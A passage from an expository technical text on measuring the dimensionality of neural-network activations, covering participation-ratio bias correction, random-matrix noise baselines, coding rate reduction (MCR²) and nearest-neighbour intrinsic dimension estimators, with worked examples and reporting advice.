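Per-token normalisation keeps every token and every direction but discards the lengths, so the vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0) become identical. Short vectors then count as much as long ones, and if length reflects how strongly the features in a text are active, that information is lost. One argument for normalising is that most current transformers normalise the residual stream before each layer, so the normalised cloud is closer to what the next layer receives. But length still affects the computation, because adding a layer's output turns a short vector much further than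 a long one. It is safest to report results both with and without normalisation.

Scaling each coordinate to the same variance is a worse default. Wang avoids it because the differences in variance between coordinates are part of what the spectrum should measure. This scaling also makes the result depend on the choice of axes.

### Correcting for the number of inputs

Even with perfect preprocessing, the participation ratio comes out too low when there are few inputs. The reason is easiest to see from another way of writing it. For $P$ centred vectors $x_i$,

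$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\text{average of } \|x_i\|^2\right)^2}{\text{average of } (x_i\cdot x_j)^2 \text{ over all pairs } i,j}.$$

Suppose all the vectors have length 1, so that the numerator is 1. The true participation ratio is then one over the average squared dot product between the vectors of two independently chosen inputs. But the estimate averages over all $P^2$ pairs, including the $P$ pairs that match an input with itself, and each of those has a squared dot product of 1. These self-pairs add about $1/P$ to the denominator, which makes the estimated ratio too small.

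Chun and colleagues derive the general rule, which also covers recordings of only some of the neurons:

$$\frac{1}{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\text{true}},$$

for $P$ inputs and $Q$ sampled neurons. The $Q$ term matters in neuroscience, where an electrode array records a tiny part of a brain region. In an artificial network we can save the whole layer, so the term drops out and only the number of inputs matters. The table shows what the rule then predicts.

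| Inputs | Measured if the true value is 30 | Measured if the true value is 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 18 | 41 |
| 483 | 28 | 185 |
| 3,000 | 29.7 | 273 |
| 31,000 | 30.0 | 297 |

The bias also shrinks differences, so with 48 inputs, a tenfold difference between two layers looks like a factor of about 2.2. Getting the error below 10% takes at least nine times as many inputs as the true participation ratio, which isn't known in advance.

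The correction is to leave out the pairs that cause the trouble. Centring complicates this, because the sample mean contains every input and subtracting it brings back products of an input with itself. Chun and colleagues therefore expand the centred formula into averages over as many as four inputs at a time, and keep only the terms in which all the inputs are different. If the neurons are also a sample, they require distinct neurons in the same way. Looping over every combination would be slow, but one can rewrite the restricted sums in terms of ordinary ones, as in this simple case:

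$$\sum_{i\ne j} r_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} r_{ij} - \sum_i r_{ii}.$$

The computing time therefore grows at the same rate as for the uncorrected formula. The numerator and denominator are each correct on average, but their ratio has a small bias, which is noticeable only in very small samples.

On synthetic data with 50 true dimensions, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. Under the rule above, the uncorrected estimate would be about 29 with 200 inputs and 100 neurons.

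To test the correction on Llama 3, Chun and colleagues took the 4,096-dimensional last-token activations for 483 sentences in each language and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. The true participation ratio is unknown here, so they checked whether the estimate changed with the sample size, and the corrected estimate barely changed. Correcting only for neurons was no better than no correction, as expected when the whole layer is available, and correcting only for inputs was as good as correcting for both. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48, the uncorrected values were much too low but still followed the broad rise and fall across the layers. The corrected values showed finer differences between layers that the bias had flattened.

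The correction can turn a small random error in the measurement into a large error in the estimate. With 48 inputs, the simple rule corrects a measured value of 41 to 281 and a measured value of 42 to 336. A corrected estimate from a few dozen inputs therefore needs an error bar.

Unequal vector lengths make the bias worse. In their appendix, Chun and colleagues replace $P$ with a smaller effective number of inputs, $P\psi$, where $\psi$ is the square of the mean squared length divided by the mean fourth power of the length. If half the vectors are twice as long as the other half, $\psi$ is 0.74. Then 483 inputs count as about 355, and a true value of 300 is estimated as 163 instead of 185. Per-token normalisation also largely removes this problem.

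The derivation also assumes that inputs are independent, but tokens from the same document are not. Wang's 31,000 tokens come from 256 sequences, so they carry less independent information than 31,000 unrelated tokens would. The corrected formula excludes pairs of a token with itself but still includes pairs of neighbouring tokens, whose vectors may be very similar. Using more documents helps more than using longer ones.

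This correction applies only to the participation ratio. For the effective rank or RankMe, the usual workaround is to repeat the calculation on a quarter, a half and all of the data, and check that the value levels off.

### What pure noise would give

A measured spectrum slopes downwards even when the true one is flat. In white noise, for example, every coordinate is independent and has the same variance $\sigma^2$, so all the true eigenvalues equal $\sigma^2$. But in a finite sample, some directions have more variance than others by chance, and sorting the eigenvalues from largest to smallest turns these differences into a downward slope.

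The Marchenko–Pastur law, a result from random matrix theory, gives the spread. Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *EigenTrack*, apply it to language-model activations. With $q = d/N$, the eigenvalues of a large white-noise matrix lie between

$$\lambda_- = \sigma^2(1-\sqrt{q})^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_+ = \sigma^2(1+\sqrt{q})^2,$$

and for $q \le 1$ their density within this range is

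$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{2\pi\sigma^2 q\lambda}.$$

For $d = 1024$, $N = 4096$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the eigenvalues run from 0.25 to 2.25, a ninefold range produced by chance alone. The participation ratio is about 819 instead of 1,024, which matches the sample-size rule (1/4096 + 1/1024 ≈ 1/819). With 100,000 rows, the range narrows to 0.81–1.21 and the participation ratio rises to 1,014. With 200 rows, the participation ratio is only 167, so a low value from a small sample may not reflect any structure in the activations.

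The law also indicates how strong a real direction must be to stand out. When one direction has extra variance added to the noise, its eigenvalue separates from the rest only if its true variance exceeds $\sigma^2(1+\sqrt{q})$, which is 1.5 in the example. A direction with a true variance of 2 has a measured eigenvalue of about 2.5, just outside the noise range, while one with a true variance of 1.4 can't be told apart from the noise by its eigenvalue. The upper edge of the noise range, $\lambda_+$, is 2.25 here, which is the measured eigenvalue for a true variance of 1.5, although Ettori and colleagues also describe $\lambda_+$ as the threshold for the true variance.

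Ettori and colleagues justify applying the law to real activations by arguing that LayerNorm leaves them centred and that their dimensions are only weakly correlated. This argument is weak for the residual stream. LayerNorm does not subtract the mean over tokens, and Qwen3 uses a variant that subtracts no mean at all. The large mean and the 99.5% direction in Qwen3-0.6B are also hard to reconcile with near-white noise. In addition, the law requires a value for $\sigma^2$, and a steadily falling spectrum has no flat floor from which to estimate it.

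*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and treats directions with eigenvalues above the noise range as task-relevant and those with eigenvalues inside it as noise. But an eigenvalue above the range is evidence only that the data are not white noise. A massive activation produces the largest outlier, and removing the ten highest-variance directions from Pythia-1B left its accuracy on science questions intact. An eigenvalue inside the range can also belong to a weak but real direction.

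Shuffling each column of the activation matrix separately gives another baseline. This destroys the correlations between coordinates but keeps the variance of each one, so the baseline needs no estimate of $\sigma^2$. However, it depends on the choice of axes.

### Split halves, other seeds and untrained networks

A split-half check repeats the measurement on two separate halves of the data. It takes little compute and can reveal that a convincing subspace is an accident of the sample. The halves should contain different documents, because having tokens from the same document in both would inflate the agreement between the two results.

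*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* contains a striking case. Its measurements concern gradients, which indicate how the model's error responds to small changes in an activation, rather than the activations themselves. For three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the 128 leading directions from 200 text samples held more than 99% of the gradients' total squared length. The paper then compares two separate sets of 200 samples:

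| Model | First half in its own 128 directions | Second half in its own 128 directions | Second half in the first half's directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.3% | 98.8% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.7% | 99.6% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.5% | 98.9% | 6.2% |

Each half appears to lie in a very compact subspace, but the two subspaces differ. By comparison, 128 random directions in Mistral's 4,096 dimensions would capture about 3% of the total on average. The small sample partly explains the apparent compactness, because 200 vectors span at most 200 dimensions, and the best 128 of those hold at least 64% of the total even if it is spread equally across all 200. The same limit applies to activations. The concentration figure alone doesn't reveal that the subspaces differ, so a claim about a particular subspace also requires comparing the two halves.

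Agreement between halves is weaker evidence for a count of dimensions, because both halves share the same sample-size bias. If the true value is 300, two halves of 48 inputs each would both give estimates of about 41. A split-half check therefore can't replace the sample-size correction.

Differences between models should be judged against the variation between training runs of the same model. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight copies of a model with GPT-2 small's architecture that differed only in their initial weights and the order of the data. Five trained successfully and performed about equally well, yet the participation ratio of their early layers ranged from 98.4 to 106.7. A gap of 5 between two such models would not be evidence of a real difference. The three failed runs scored much lower, between 30 and 46.

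Comparing a trained network with an untrained one of the same architecture separates what the trained network learned from what the architecture and the text produce on their own. The untrained network's activations still have structure, because common words recur and give similar vectors each time. The comparison shows that training produces the low effective rank in the middle layers. Eliasof found that effective rank is flat across layers at the start of training and that the dip develops later. In Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the first token's enormous activation and the drop in entropy appear together around step 1,000 of 143,000.

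### What to report

A reader can interpret or repeat a measurement of this kind only if its report states:

- the model and checkpoint, the text, and the number of documents and tokens;
- the exact place in the network, including whether it comes before or after a normalisation step;
- which token positions the matrix includes, and what happened to the first token;
- whether the vectors were raw or normalised, whether they were centred, and in which order;
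- the formula as an equation, together with the largest eigenvalue's share of the variance;
- how the result changes with the number of inputs, or a corrected estimate with an error bar;
- the spread across split halves and training seeds, and the values for noise and for an untrained network.

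## Measuring volume with the coding rate

Unlike the participation ratio and the effective rank, the coding rate depends on how large a region the activations fill. It estimates the information needed per vector to store them to a chosen precision. It is mainly used for comparisons. If the activations from each labelled group of inputs need much less information per vector than the whole set, the groups lie in different parts of the space.

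### Counting small balls

Suppose we want to store $m$ activation vectors with $d$ coordinates each, and can tolerate errors of length about $\epsilon$. The vectors form the columns of a matrix $Z$, the transpose of an activation matrix. We find the number of bits needed by counting how many balls of radius $\epsilon$ fit into the region that the vectors fill. This argument goes back to *Segmentation of Multivariate Mixed Data via Lossy Data Coding and Compression* (Ma, Derksen and colleagues, 2006).

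An error of length $\epsilon$ that is equally likely to point in any direction has variance $\epsilon^2/d$ along each coordinate. The vectors themselves have the second-moment matrix $S = ZZ^\top/m$, which is the covariance matrix without the step of subtracting the mean. A vector plus its error therefore has second moment $S + (\epsilon^2/d)I$. A cloud with second moment $M$ fills an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to $\sqrt{\det M}$, and the error ball is the case $M = (\epsilon^2/d)I$. Dividing one volume by the other gives the number of balls:

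$$\sqrt{\frac{\det\left(S+\frac{\epsilon^2}{d}I\right)}{\det\left(\frac{\epsilon^2}{d}I\right)}} = \sqrt{\det\left(I+\frac{d}{m\epsilon^2}ZZ^\top\right)}.$$

This ignores the gaps between balls. To store a vector, we only have to record which ball it falls in, and picking one ball out of $n$ takes $\log n$ units of information. The coding rate is therefore

$$R(Z) = \frac12\log\det\left(I+\frac{d}{m\epsilon^2}ZZ^\top\right).$$

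With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits.

The determinant of a matrix is the product of its eigenvalues. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ are the eigenvalues of $S$, then

$$R = \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(1+\frac{d\lambda_i}{\epsilon^2}\right).$$

The coding rate is therefore also a function of eigenvalues, but those of the uncentred second moment. The precision $\epsilon$ sets a soft threshold at $\lambda = \epsilon^2/d$. Directions with eigenvalues far below this threshold add almost nothing to the rate, while each doubling of an eigenvalue far above it adds about 0.35 nats.

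For unit vectors, the eigenvalues add up to 1 and average $1/d$, so $\epsilon^2$ is the threshold as a fraction of the average eigenvalue. A common choice is $\epsilon^2 = 0.5$, which is fairly coarse. If 1,024 eigenvalues fall as $1/k$, only the first 272 lie above that threshold. The coding rate of unit vectors is lowest when they all lie on one line, at $\frac12\log(1+d/\epsilon^2)$, and highest when they spread evenly over every dimension, at $\frac d2\log(1+1/\epsilon^2)$. With 256 dimensions and $\epsilon^2=0.5$, the rate ranges from 3.1 to 140.6 nats.

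The formula assumes many more vectors than dimensions. The total code length for the set is $(m+d)R$, because the directions also need to be encoded, and dividing by $m$ gives approximately $R$ only if $d/m$ is small. For the 483 last-token vectors per language that Chun and colleagues took from Llama 3, with 4,096 dimensions, the total code length per vector would be 9.5 times $R$. In that case $R$ no longer approximates the storage needed per vector, but it can still be used to compare sets of the same size.

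### The whole and its groups

Now divide the vectors into labelled groups $Z_1,\dots,Z_k$ of sizes $m_1,\dots,m_k$. Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, define the rate reduction as the coding rate of the whole minus the weighted average rate of the groups:

$$\Delta R = R(Z) - \sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{m_j}{m}R(Z_j).$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when every group has the same second-moment matrix.

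Take $d=4$, $\epsilon^2=0.5$ and vectors of length 1, so that $d/\epsilon^2 = 8$. There are two equally large classes. Every vector of the first is $(1,0,0,0)$ or its negative, and every vector of the second is $(0,1,0,0)$ or its negative. The whole set has eigenvalues ½, ½, 0 and 0, which gives

$$R = \tfrac12(\ln 5+\ln 5) = 1.609.$$

Each class has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 1, so its rate is $\frac12\ln 9 = 1.099$. The rate reduction is 0.511 nats.

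If both classes instead spread evenly over both axes, the whole set is the same as before, so its spectrum cannot distinguish the two cases and $R$ is still 1.609. But each class now also has eigenvalues ½ and ½, so the within-class rate is 1.609 too and the reduction is 0.

Classes can be easy to tell apart even when the reduction is zero. If every vector of one class is at $(1,0,0,0)$ and every vector of the other is at $(-1,0,0,0)$, a linear classifier separates them perfectly, but their second-moment matrices are identical because squaring removes the sign. This arrangement occurs in neural networks, for example in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues.

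This makes centring riskier here than for a covariance spectrum. If each class has collapsed to a point, one at $(1,0,0,0)$ and the other at $(0,1,0,0)$, the reduction is 0.511 without centring. Subtracting the overall mean moves the two points to opposite sides of the origin, and the reduction drops to 0. Leaving the mean in is less harmful than for effective rank, because the logarithm limits how much any one direction can add. In a 1,024-dimensional layer where the mean accounts for 39% of the squared length, as Wang found in the last layer of Qwen3-0.6B, the mean direction adds about 3.3 nats out of a possible 562.

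### Scale, precision and group size

Multiplying the vectors by 10 has the same effect as dividing $\epsilon^2$ by 100. In the example, it raises the rate reduction from 0.511 to 2.651 without changing how the classes lie relative to each other. Two layers or two networks are therefore comparable only after normalisation. The type of normalisation also matters, because dividing each vector by its root mean square instead of its length gives vectors of length 2 in the example and a rate reduction of 1.085.

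Yu and colleagues allow us to normalise either by giving every vector length 1 or by scaling each class so that its average squared length is 1. Only the first method is safe for language models, because of massive activations. In the earlier example of a 256-token text in a 1,024-dimensional layer, the first vector is 1,000 times as long as the others. If we scale only the average, the other 255 tokens together add at most 0.26 nats to the coding rate at $\epsilon^2=0.5$.

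The next table shows how $\epsilon$ affects the two-class example. The last column is for a different arrangement, in which each class spreads evenly over its own two axes, so the whole set uses all four axes.

| $\epsilon^2$ | $R$, one axis per class | Within-class rate | Reduction, one axis per class | Reduction, two axes per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.549 | 0.144 | 0.118 |
| 0.5 | 1.609 | 1.099 | 0.511 | 0.588 |
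| 0.05 | 3.714 | 2.197 | 1.516 | 2.375 |
| 0.005 | 5.994 | 3.343 | 2.651 | 4.613 |

The ranking of the two arrangements reverses at about $\epsilon^2 = 0.92$, so a comparison that holds at one precision can fail at another. The reduction also keeps growing as $\epsilon$ shrinks, by about 1.15 nats for every tenfold cut in $\epsilon^2$ in the one-axis case, because the whole set has variance in directions where each class has none. If every class has some variance in every direction that the whole set uses, the reduction levels off at a finite value. When $\epsilon$ is very small, directions with hardly any variance count in full, including those that are only noise.

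A rare class adds little to the reduction, even when it is well separated. If the first class makes up 95% of the vectors and the second 5%, still on separate axes, the reduction is 0.146 instead of 0.511. Very small groups can inflate the reduction, because a few vectors can't fill many dimensions. In the earlier example where both classes spread over both axes, the reduction was 0. Giving every vector its own meaningless label raises it to 0.511, because a single unit vector always has a rate of 1.099.

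The bias is large in a high-dimensional layer. A large set of unit vectors spread evenly over 1,024 dimensions has a coding rate of 562 nats at $\epsilon^2=0.5$. A random group of 50 of them has a rate of about 93, so random labels with groups of this size give a reduction of about 470. The remedy is to shuffle the labels, keeping the group sizes fixed, and to report how much the reduction for the real labels exceeds the reduction for the shuffled ones.

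### Training a network to maximise it

Ma and colleagues divided mixed data into groups by choosing the division with the shortest total code. Yu and colleagues turned this idea into a training objective for neural networks called maximal coding rate reduction, or MCR². The network learns to spread out its representations of the whole dataset while compressing those within each class.

They proved what the best arrangement is when each class lies in a subspace with a fixed maximum dimension. If the space has room for all the classes, their subspaces are at right angles to one another. If $\epsilon$ is also small enough, each class uses as many dimensions as its limit allows, with equal variance along all of them except possibly one. The last column of the table above shows why, since at fine precision a class with two axes of its own scores higher than a class with one.

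Ordinary classifiers are trained with the cross-entropy loss, which rewards only a high probability for the correct label. *A Global Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction* (2024) describes how this loss tends to pull all the examples of a class towards a single vector late in training, a phenomenon called neural collapse. *ReduNet* (2021) points out that collapse reduces the coding rate of all the classes together as well as the rate within each class. For ten equal-sized classes in 128 dimensions at $\epsilon^2=0.5$, the rate reduction is 13.6 nats if the classes collapse to vectors at right angles to each other, and 49.9 nats if each class fills 12 dimensions of its own.

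Yu and colleagues tested the objective on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a standard image network (ResNet-18) modified to give 128-dimensional outputs. During training the rate of the whole rose and the within-class rate fell. The outputs of each class spanned more than ten dimensions and were nearly perpendicular to those of other classes, and cross-entropy training gave much less varied ones. To classify a new image, they picked the class whose subspace lay nearest to its output. They then replaced a share of the training labels with random ones:

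| Share of labels corrupted | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, MCR² |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.9% | 91.2% |
| 20% | 86.1% | 89.7% |
| 30% | 79.2% | 88.2% |
| 40% | 72.5% | 86.7% |
| 50% | 60.4% | 84.3% |

MCR² and cross-entropy perform about equally when few labels are wrong, so the advantage of MCR² is robustness rather than accuracy. Both methods used the same training settings, and cross-entropy might have done better with settings tuned for it. Yu and colleagues do not establish why MCR² tolerates wrong labels so well.

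The objective worked less well without labels. Yu and colleagues treated the altered copies of each image as a separate class, and found that the coding rate of the whole set rose quickly early on and training then stalled. Clustering the resulting vectors recovered the true classes with 57% accuracy. A rescaled objective, which compressed the vectors before expanding them, reached 68%. The theorem describes the best arrangement, but training may not reach it. *A Local Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction via Error Bounds* (2026) still describes the theory of how this objective behaves under optimisation as limited.

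Researchers later derived network architectures from the objective. In ReduNet, each layer is one step of an algorithm that increases the rate reduction. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) introduced CRATE, which replaces the labelled classes with a set of learned subspaces. One step of compressing the tokens towards these subspaces looks almost exactly like an attention layer, and a further step makes the vectors sparse. *Interpretable and Sparse Linear Attention with Decoupled Membership-Subspace Modeling via MCR2 Objective* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a descendant that beat its predecessor by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) adds a version of CRATE for text.

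A network derived from the coding rate doesn't necessarily reduce it. Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found that CRATE's attention step increases the coding rate it was designed to reduce. The derivation approximates $\log x$ near 1 by $(x-1)-\frac12(x-1)^2$ and then drops the first term. The remaining term falls as $x$ grows, so a step that reduces it pushes the eigenvalues up. In a simulation with 12 such layers, random 384-dimensional tokens and six subspaces, the coding rate against the subspaces increased at every layer.

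The complete CRATE network, which includes the sparsifying step, did better. Hu and colleagues computed the full objective, which combines the rates with a penalty on nonzero entries, at each layer. Before training, the objective improved over roughly the first nine layers and then got worse. Training made it worse at almost every layer, even as the network learned its task. So we have to measure whether a network's layers maximise the rate reduction rather than assume it, even when the architecture was derived from that idea.

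### Measuring networks trained in other ways

The formula needs only vectors and labels, so it applies to any network. *Frustratingly Easy Transferability Estimation* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used it to predict which pretrained network, and which of its layers, would be the best starting point for a new task. The paper's score, TransRate, is the rate reduction of the new task's examples, grouped by label. In two experiments on how many layers of an image network to keep, it was the only score that picked the best layer both times. Its rankings of networks also remained fairly reliable with as few as 50 examples per class. The small-group bias probably did little harm there because the examples and labels were the same for every network.

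Huang and colleagues define $\epsilon$ differently, writing the rate with $1/(n\epsilon)$ in place of $d/(m\epsilon^2)$, and set it to $10^{-4}$. For a layer with 512 dimensions, that corresponds to $\epsilon^2 = 0.05$ in the notation used above. They report that the scores barely change once $\epsilon$ is below some threshold, as one would expect if every class has a little variance in every direction. They also centre the data, so two classes of equal size that had each collapsed to a point would score zero.

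Huang and colleagues interpret the score as an estimate of mutual information, or how much the activations reveal about the label, but it can be much larger than the true value. A label with two equally likely values carries only 0.693 nats, yet the two-class example reaches 2.651 at $\epsilon^2=0.005$. The coding rate treats the whole set as one Gaussian cloud, which overstates the information needed to encode it when it consists of separate clumps. The score can still be good for ranking networks.

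A recent measurement comes from neuroscience. Bae and Cha (2026), in *Neural Data Needs Semantic Tokenization*, trained artificial networks on recordings of mouse brains and wanted to know what the networks' internal vectors were organised around. The data came from 243 recording sessions, each with different neurons, in which mice turned a wheel in response to an image. Their own method, TWS, divides each trial at the moments when the image appears and the mouse starts to move. The alternative, PerceiverIO, doesn't receive these times. They scaled the vector for each trial to length 1, set $\epsilon^2=0.5$, and grouped the same trials both by whether the mouse moved and by session:

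| Network | Coding rate | Reduction by movement | Reduction by session |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWS, untrained | 11.7 | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| TWS, trained on behaviour | 39.7 | 0.84 | 12.7 |
| TWS, pretrained and then trained on behaviour | 28.3 | 0.61 | 7.0 |
| PerceiverIO, untrained | 10.1 | 0.03 | 3.0 |
| PerceiverIO, trained on behaviour | 56.1 | 0.38 | 14.3 |

Training expanded the activation cloud and strengthened its grouping by both session and movement. Pretraining cut the session structure almost in half and kept most of the movement structure. Bae and Cha wanted this result because a network organised around sessions is of little use for a new session. They warn that the absolute values depend on $\epsilon$ and on the overall volume, and they compare only large differences.

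Even some large differences in this table are easy to misread. TWS receives the time of the first movement as an input, and that time nearly determines the movement label, which explains part of its lead over PerceiverIO on movement. The movement and session columns can't be compared with each other, because the session grouping has 243 groups averaging about 630 trials, the movement grouping has two very large groups, and the table has no shuffled-label baseline. The 12.7 in the session column also can't be the amount of information about the session, which is at most 5.5 nats for 243 sessions.

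Few researchers seem to have measured rate reduction in the layers of ordinary language models, although Yu and colleagues suggested tracking it from layer to layer in 2020. Li and colleagues' large study of language-model geometry relies on the effective rank and the spectral exponent, neither of which uses labels. *AugGPT* (2023) applies TransRate to text, but to judge artificially generated training examples for text classifiers rather than to study a model's layers.

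One could collect token vectors from texts in nine languages, scale each to length 1, take equally many from each language, and compute the rate reduction at every layer with the same $\epsilon$. This would indicate the layer at which the languages lie in the most distinct subspaces. One would also need to report the coding rate of the whole set and a shuffled-label baseline, and repeat the measurement with at least one other value of $\epsilon$.

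### High rate reduction and new environments

A high rate reduction depends on which labels go with which region of activation space, but it gives no indication of why they go together. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, built a small example in which this is disastrous. Each input has two on/off properties. One always matches the label. The other, which stands for something like the background of a photograph, disagrees with the label with probability $\delta$. A network that ignores the reliable property and places inputs on two perpendicular axes according to the background has a rate reduction of

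$$\log\left(1+\frac a2\right)-\frac12\log(1+a)-\frac12\log\left(1+\frac{a^2}{1+a}\,\delta(1-\delta)\right), \qquad a=\frac{d}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The first two terms are the best value that any network can reach here. With $a=8$ they give the familiar 0.511.

If the background is misleading in 1% of the training examples, the rate reduction is 0.477, or 93% of the maximum, and a classifier reading the network's output is wrong 1% of the time. In an environment where the background is misleading in 99% of cases, the same classifier is wrong 99% of the time, but the rate reduction is still 0.477 because $\delta(1-\delta)$ is the same for 0.01 and 0.99. The two classes have swapped axes, and the formula uses labels only to form groups. So measuring the rate reduction on the new data wouldn't expose the failure either.

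Zhou and colleagues prove that, for any fixed precision and any number of training environments, the gap from the maximum can be arbitrarily small while the error in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 100%. A common remedy for such failures is to require one solution to be optimal in every training environment. They show that a version of this requirement for the coding rate doesn't help, because the background-reading network satisfies it. The exact maximum favours the reliable property whenever the background is sometimes misleading, but the margin in the example above is only 0.034 nats, which imperfect training could easily miss.

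They also trained an image network with MCR² on Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. On test images with the opposite pairing, the network classified 57% of the landbirds correctly but only 11% of the waterbirds, for a combined accuracy of 47%. This suggests that the theoretical failure could occur in practice, but it isn't evidence that MCR² is more prone to it than ordinary training, because the results table has no network trained with cross-entropy.

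## Estimating the dimension of curved data

Points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 have a variance of ½ along each of two perpendicular directions. The two eigenvalues are equal, so the participation ratio and the covariance effective rank are both 2. Eigenvalue summaries like these measure the dimension of the flat space that holds the data. The circle's intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally, is 1, because the angle alone specifies any point.

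The participation ratio of curved data can be much larger than its intrinsic dimension. The curve (cos *t*, sin *t*, cos 2*t*, sin 2*t*, …, cos 50*t*, sin 50*t*) spans 100 dimensions with the same variance in each, so its participation ratio is 100, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because *t* alone determines every point.

Intrinsic dimension shows up in how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. On a curve, doubling a small radius around a point takes in twice as many data points. On a surface it takes in four times as many, and in $d$ dimensions $2^d$ times as many. If $P(x,r)$ is the probability that a data point falls within distance $r$ of $x$, the pointwise dimension at $x$ is

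$$d(x) = \lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log P(x,r)}{\log r}.$$

A finite sample has no points at arbitrarily small distances, so we have to estimate this limit from the distances between nearby points.

### Two nearest neighbours

The TwoNN estimator, which comes from *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018), takes four steps:

1. For each point $i$, find the distances $r_{i,1}$ and $r_{i,2}$ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.
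2. Take the ratio $\mu_i = r_{i,2}/r_{i,1}$, which is at least 1.
3. Average $\ln \mu_i$ over all $N$ points.
4. Divide 1 by that average: $\hat d = N/\sum_i \ln\mu_i$.

A mean log ratio of 0.05 therefore gives 20 dimensions. The second neighbour is then typically only about 5% farther away than the first. A mean of 0.04 would give 25, so at high dimensions the estimate depends on very small differences in distance.

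This works if the data have constant density inside the small ball that reaches the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in that ball. The chance that it lies within $r_{i,2}/\mu$ of the centre is the smaller ball's share of the volume, $\mu^{-d}$. The ratio of the two distances therefore exceeds $\mu$ with probability $\mu^{-d}$, so the average of its logarithm is $1/d$.

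The density cancels out of each ratio, because packing the points more tightly shrinks both distances by the same factor. Centring, rotating or rescaling the whole cloud also leaves the ratios unchanged. A single token with a massive activation can ruin a covariance spectrum, but it contributes only one of the $N$ ratios.

Exact duplicates make the ratio undefined because their nearest-neighbour distance is zero. They occur in language models that process text from left to right, where the first token's vector depends on that token alone, so texts that begin with the same token give identical vectors at the first position. It is best to remove these duplicates before estimating the dimension.

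Some programs instead fit a straight line to $-\ln(1-F(\mu))$ against $\ln\mu$, where $F(\mu)$ is the fraction of ratios below $\mu$, and use the slope as the estimate of the dimension. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) describes this version. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), it was one of the best of the methods that assume the data are locally flat.

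### Larger neighbourhoods

Two neighbours per point is very little information. The maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) uses $k$ of them. If $T_j(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $j$-th neighbour, the local estimate is

$$\hat d(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k(x)}{T_j(x)}\right]^{-1}.$$

Setting $k=2$ in the MLE gives one point's contribution to TwoNN. To combine the points, the usual method averages the reciprocals of the local estimates and then inverts the result. Local estimates of 10 and 30 then give 15, whereas a plain average gives 20, so two programs can disagree because they average differently. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) uses the MLE on GPT-2 medium because its variance is much lower than TwoNN's. However, the MLE assumes that the data is flat and evenly dense out to the $k$-th neighbour, while TwoNN assumes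 this only out to the second.

Neighbourhood size also changes what the estimate describes. Suppose a circle of radius 1 is drawn with a pen 0.01 wide. Neighbourhoods much smaller than 0.01 contain points spread over an area, so they give a dimension of 2. Neighbourhoods about 0.1 across contain a short piece of line and give 1. Larger ones include the circle's curvature, which makes the formula unreliable. A layer's activations may have this kind of thickness in hundreds of directions, in which case small neighbourhoods can give much higher estimates than large ones.

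Gride, a generalisation of TwoNN by Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, makes this dependence measurable. It compares the distances to the $k$-th and $2k$-th neighbours. The ratio $\mu = r_{2k}/r_k$ has the density

$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d-1)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)\,\mu^{d(2k-1)+1}},$$

where $B$ is the beta function, and the estimate is the $d$ that makes the observed ratios most likely. With $k=1$ this is TwoNN again. Repeating the calculation for $k = 1, 2, 4, 8$ and so on gives a curve of dimension against scale, and a flat stretch of that curve is the best place to read off a value.

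Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, did this for OPT and Pythia language models and three speech models. They tried values of $k$ up to 4,096 and picked the flattest stretch by eye, which gave a $k$ between 16 and 128 for the fully trained language models. Halving or doubling $k$ moved the layer with the highest dimension by at most four layers, and usually less.

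### Small samples and noise

In high dimensions, no realistic sample contains local neighbourhoods. If 5,000 points are spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1, a point at the centre has on average one neighbour within a distance of $5000^{-1/d}$. That distance is 0.65 in 20 dimensions and 0.92 in 100. Reducing it to 0.1 in 20 dimensions would take $10^{20}$ points. For points away from the centre, the neighbourhood extends past the edge of the ball, where there is no data. The number of neighbours within a distance $r$ then grows more slowly than $r^d$, so the dimension estimate is too low.

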